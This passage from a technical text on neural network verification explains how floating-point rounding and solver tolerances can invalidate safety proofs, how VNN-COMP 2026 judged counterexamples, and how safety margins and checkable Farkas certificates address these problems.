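Verifying networks in series is thus quite feasible when the generator has few inputs. None of the three series benchmarks adds a separate perturbation to every pixel, so the results provide little evidence about the noise buffer problem.

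### How a margin of 10⁻⁶ disappears

A 32-bit floating-point number, the usual format in machine learning, keeps 24 binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. The computer rounds after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions.

Suppose the inputs to the example network lie in [−1, 0.05], where its largest output is 0.55, and the limit is 0.550001. The property holds with a margin of 10⁻⁶. Now suppose the final sum also contains the terms +100 and −100, which cancel and leave the mathematical function unchanged. If the program adds these two terms first, the output at x = 0.05 is 0.55 to seven digits. If a program with the same weights and number format adds 100 to 0.55 first, it has to round 100.55 to the nearest 32-bit number, about 100.550003. Subtracting 100 then leaves 0.550003, which is above the limit.

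Parallel hardware can change the order of additions from one run to the next, and software libraries switch between several convolution algorithms. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), the resulting numerical differences are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing verifiers produce.

The verifier's arithmetic can also change a verdict. MILP solvers accept a constraint if the violation is below a tolerance, typically 10⁻⁶. On [−1, 1] the example network's output never exceeds 0.75, so a limit of 0.750001 holds. But the solver may let z₁ be 10⁻⁶ too high and z₂ 10⁻⁶ too low, which gives an output of 0.750002 and the verdict "violated". Accepting a false property is the more dangerous error. If the limit is 0.7499995, the property is false by 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a solver that ignores differences below 10⁻⁶ may return "holds".

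Loose bounds on the units make these errors larger. Solvers also allow binary variables to be slightly fractional. If a unit's upper bound is u = 1,000 and the solver accepts δ = 0.00001 as zero, the constraint z ≤ uδ lets an inactive unit output 0.01.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds hold for the real-number network, and practically sound if they hold for every output that the deployed program can produce. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. They also constructed networks that pass verification but behave differently in certain deployment environments, and all the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Because they built these networks deliberately, the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces such behaviour. The result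 matters most when the user doesn't trust the network's supplier.

VNN-LIB 2.0 at least makes the assumption about arithmetic explicit. The word `real` in the query above lets the solver treat the networks as real-number functions, and Roy and colleagues state that the answer may then be unsound for the running program. If the query uses `float32` instead, the solver can't make that simplification, but the query still doesn't identify a single program, because ONNX has no formal semantics and its files omit many details of how the software carries out each operation.

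### Which counterexamples count

Rounding also makes it hard to judge a counterexample. Earlier competitions accepted one if it satisfied the specification to within a tolerance. With a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on the input, x = 0.0501 would count as inside [−1, 0.05], and its output of 0.5501 exceeds the limit of 0.550001. One tool could then correctly prove the property while another received credit for refuting it.

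In 2026, the organisers checked the input against the specification with no tolerance. This is strict even for ordinary decimals. The 32-bit number nearest to 0.05 is about 0.0500000007, which lies just outside the set, so a tool would have to return a slightly smaller one. The organisers then ignored whatever output the tool had reported and ran the network themselves, using a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU. They sorted the results into two classes:

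- If the output breaks the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that returned "holds" loses 150 points.
- If the output breaks the property only when they allow an error of up to 10⁻⁴, the counterexample still earns full points, but it does not count against tools that claimed a proof.

The reference program therefore decides borderline cases. If it added 100 first in the example above, its output of 0.550003 would count as a real violation, and a tool that had correctly proved the property over the real numbers would lose points. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule makes results reproducible but cannot settle such cases for every implementation. The rule is a sensible compromise for a competition, but in a safety assessment, engineers should run counterexamples through the program they intend to deploy.

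### Leaving room for rounding

Verifiers usually handle rounding error with outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. The bounds then always contain the exact real-number value, but they may not contain the deployed program's value. In the example, a verifier that adds 100 first bounds the output at x = 0.05 between about 0.549995 and 0.550003, which includes both programs' outputs. A verifier that cancels +100 and −100 first gets an interval around 0.55 with a width of about 10⁻⁷, which excludes the second program's output. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds contain the deployed value if the verifier uses an order of additions that makes this value as extreme as possible. Finding such an order is another problem, and they argue that practical soundness takes significantly more computation than theoretical soundness.

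A simpler remedy is to require a safety margin. If rounding can move the output by at most m, it is enough to prove that the real-number maximum is at most the limit minus m. A standard result gives a suitable m. When a program adds n products wᵢzᵢ, in any order, the rounding error is at most about

n · u · Σ|wᵢzᵢ|, where u = 2⁻²⁴ ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁸ for 32-bit numbers.

The bias counts as one of the n terms. ReLU never enlarges an error, so we can carry these bounds forward, multiplying them by the absolute values of the next layer's weights and adding that layer's own rounding error. For the original example network, m is just below 10⁻⁶. Adding the terms +100 and −100 to the final sum raises m to about 5 × 10⁻⁵. A limit of 0.550001 then correctly fails the test, while the original limit of 0.8 passes easily.

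We can use the computed optimum to tell how much rounding error is tolerable. To compare decisions, we can treat the deployed program as a copy of the network whose scores each differ from the original's by at most m. By the 2ε rule, the program chooses the same class as the network wherever the network's leading score is ahead by more than 2m.

This estimate assumes that the program computes ordinary sums in a known number format. A program that uses 16-bit numbers or a different convolution algorithm needs its own error bound. The estimate also becomes looser with depth, as interval arithmetic does. If a network produces very large intermediate values, m may be so large that no proof succeeds. This is reasonable, because such a network's output may depend on the order of additions.

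Engineers can also make the deployed arithmetic more predictable. Some libraries always carry out operations in the same order, although *TAO* (2025) notes that this takes non-trivial extra running time and engineering work. Szász and colleagues mention that fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a fixed number of digits after the point, could bound rounding errors and make practically sound verification possible. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* instead verifies the program that computes the network, so the proof covers the program's rounding. This approach probably suits a small embedded controller better than a large network on a GPU.

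### Proofs that a small program can check

None of these remedies protects against a programming error in the verifier, and comparing tools reveals only some of them. SobolBox, a VNN-COMP entry that searches for extreme outputs, returns "holds" if the search finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as unsound, yet the competition counted all 59 of its "holds" answers on LinearizeNN as correct, since the property was in fact true each time. α,β-CROWN's only incorrect result in the main track was on SoundnessBench, whose creators deliberately hid counterexamples. (The count of incorrect results includes missing counterexamples, so this was not necessarily a false proof.)

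Certificates, such as the exact multipliers that Gokavarapu proposes, let someone check a proof without trusting the solver. In the proof that f ≤ 0.8 by splitting on the first unit, for example, any violation in the active branch would have to satisfy four inequalities:

| Inequality | Source | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ − x ≤ 0.5 | first unit is active | 1 |
| −z₂ ≤ 0 | ReLU output is not negative | 1/2 |
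| 2x − z₂ ≤ 0.5 | ReLU output is at least its input | 1/2 |
| z₂ − z₁ ≤ −0.8 | output is at least 0.8 | 1 |

If we multiply each inequality by its multiplier and add the results, all the variables cancel and leave 0 ≤ −0.05, which is impossible. In general, a system Av ≤ b has no solution if there is a vector y ≥ 0, called a Farkas certificate, with yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0. Gokavarapu gives a checker that tests only these three conditions, using exact fractions.

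The size of the margin no longer affects the check. With a limit of 0.750001, the same multipliers give 0 ≤ −0.000001, which is still impossible. Solvers usually return rounded multipliers, so the verifier must first convert them to fractions that make the variables cancel exactly. A complete proof needs a certificate for every branch and proofs of any bounds it uses, and the checker must confirm that the branches cover every case. The proof is still about the real-number network, so its limit should already include the margin m for the deployed program's rounding.

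Checking one certificate takes little computation. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves that checking time grows linearly with the number of non-zero coefficients and the length of the fractions. The number of branches is the larger problem. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proofs from the verifier Marabou can grow exponentially with the number of units. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) explains that a method that always produced short proofs would settle a major open problem by showing that NP equals coNP.

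Many proofs contain unnecessary steps. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) presents algorithms that remove facts the verifier derived during its search but the final proof doesn't use. The best algorithm made proofs 37 to 82 per cent smaller and cut checking time by 30 to 88 per cent. It added 7 to 20 per cent to the verifier's running time, which seems worthwhile if several people will check the same proof.

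According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), the checker built into Marabou uses floating-point numbers, so rounding could affect its verdict too. *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023) presents a replacement that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic and is written in a language that allows a formal proof that the checker is correct. It is slower than the original, and its developers had not yet finished that proof. If a certificate fails the check, the user learns which branch is in doubt and can pass that branch to a solver that uses exact arithmetic.

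VNN-COMP 2026 did not require certificates. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal, and Roy and colleagues have received proposals for a standard certificate format in VNN-LIB.
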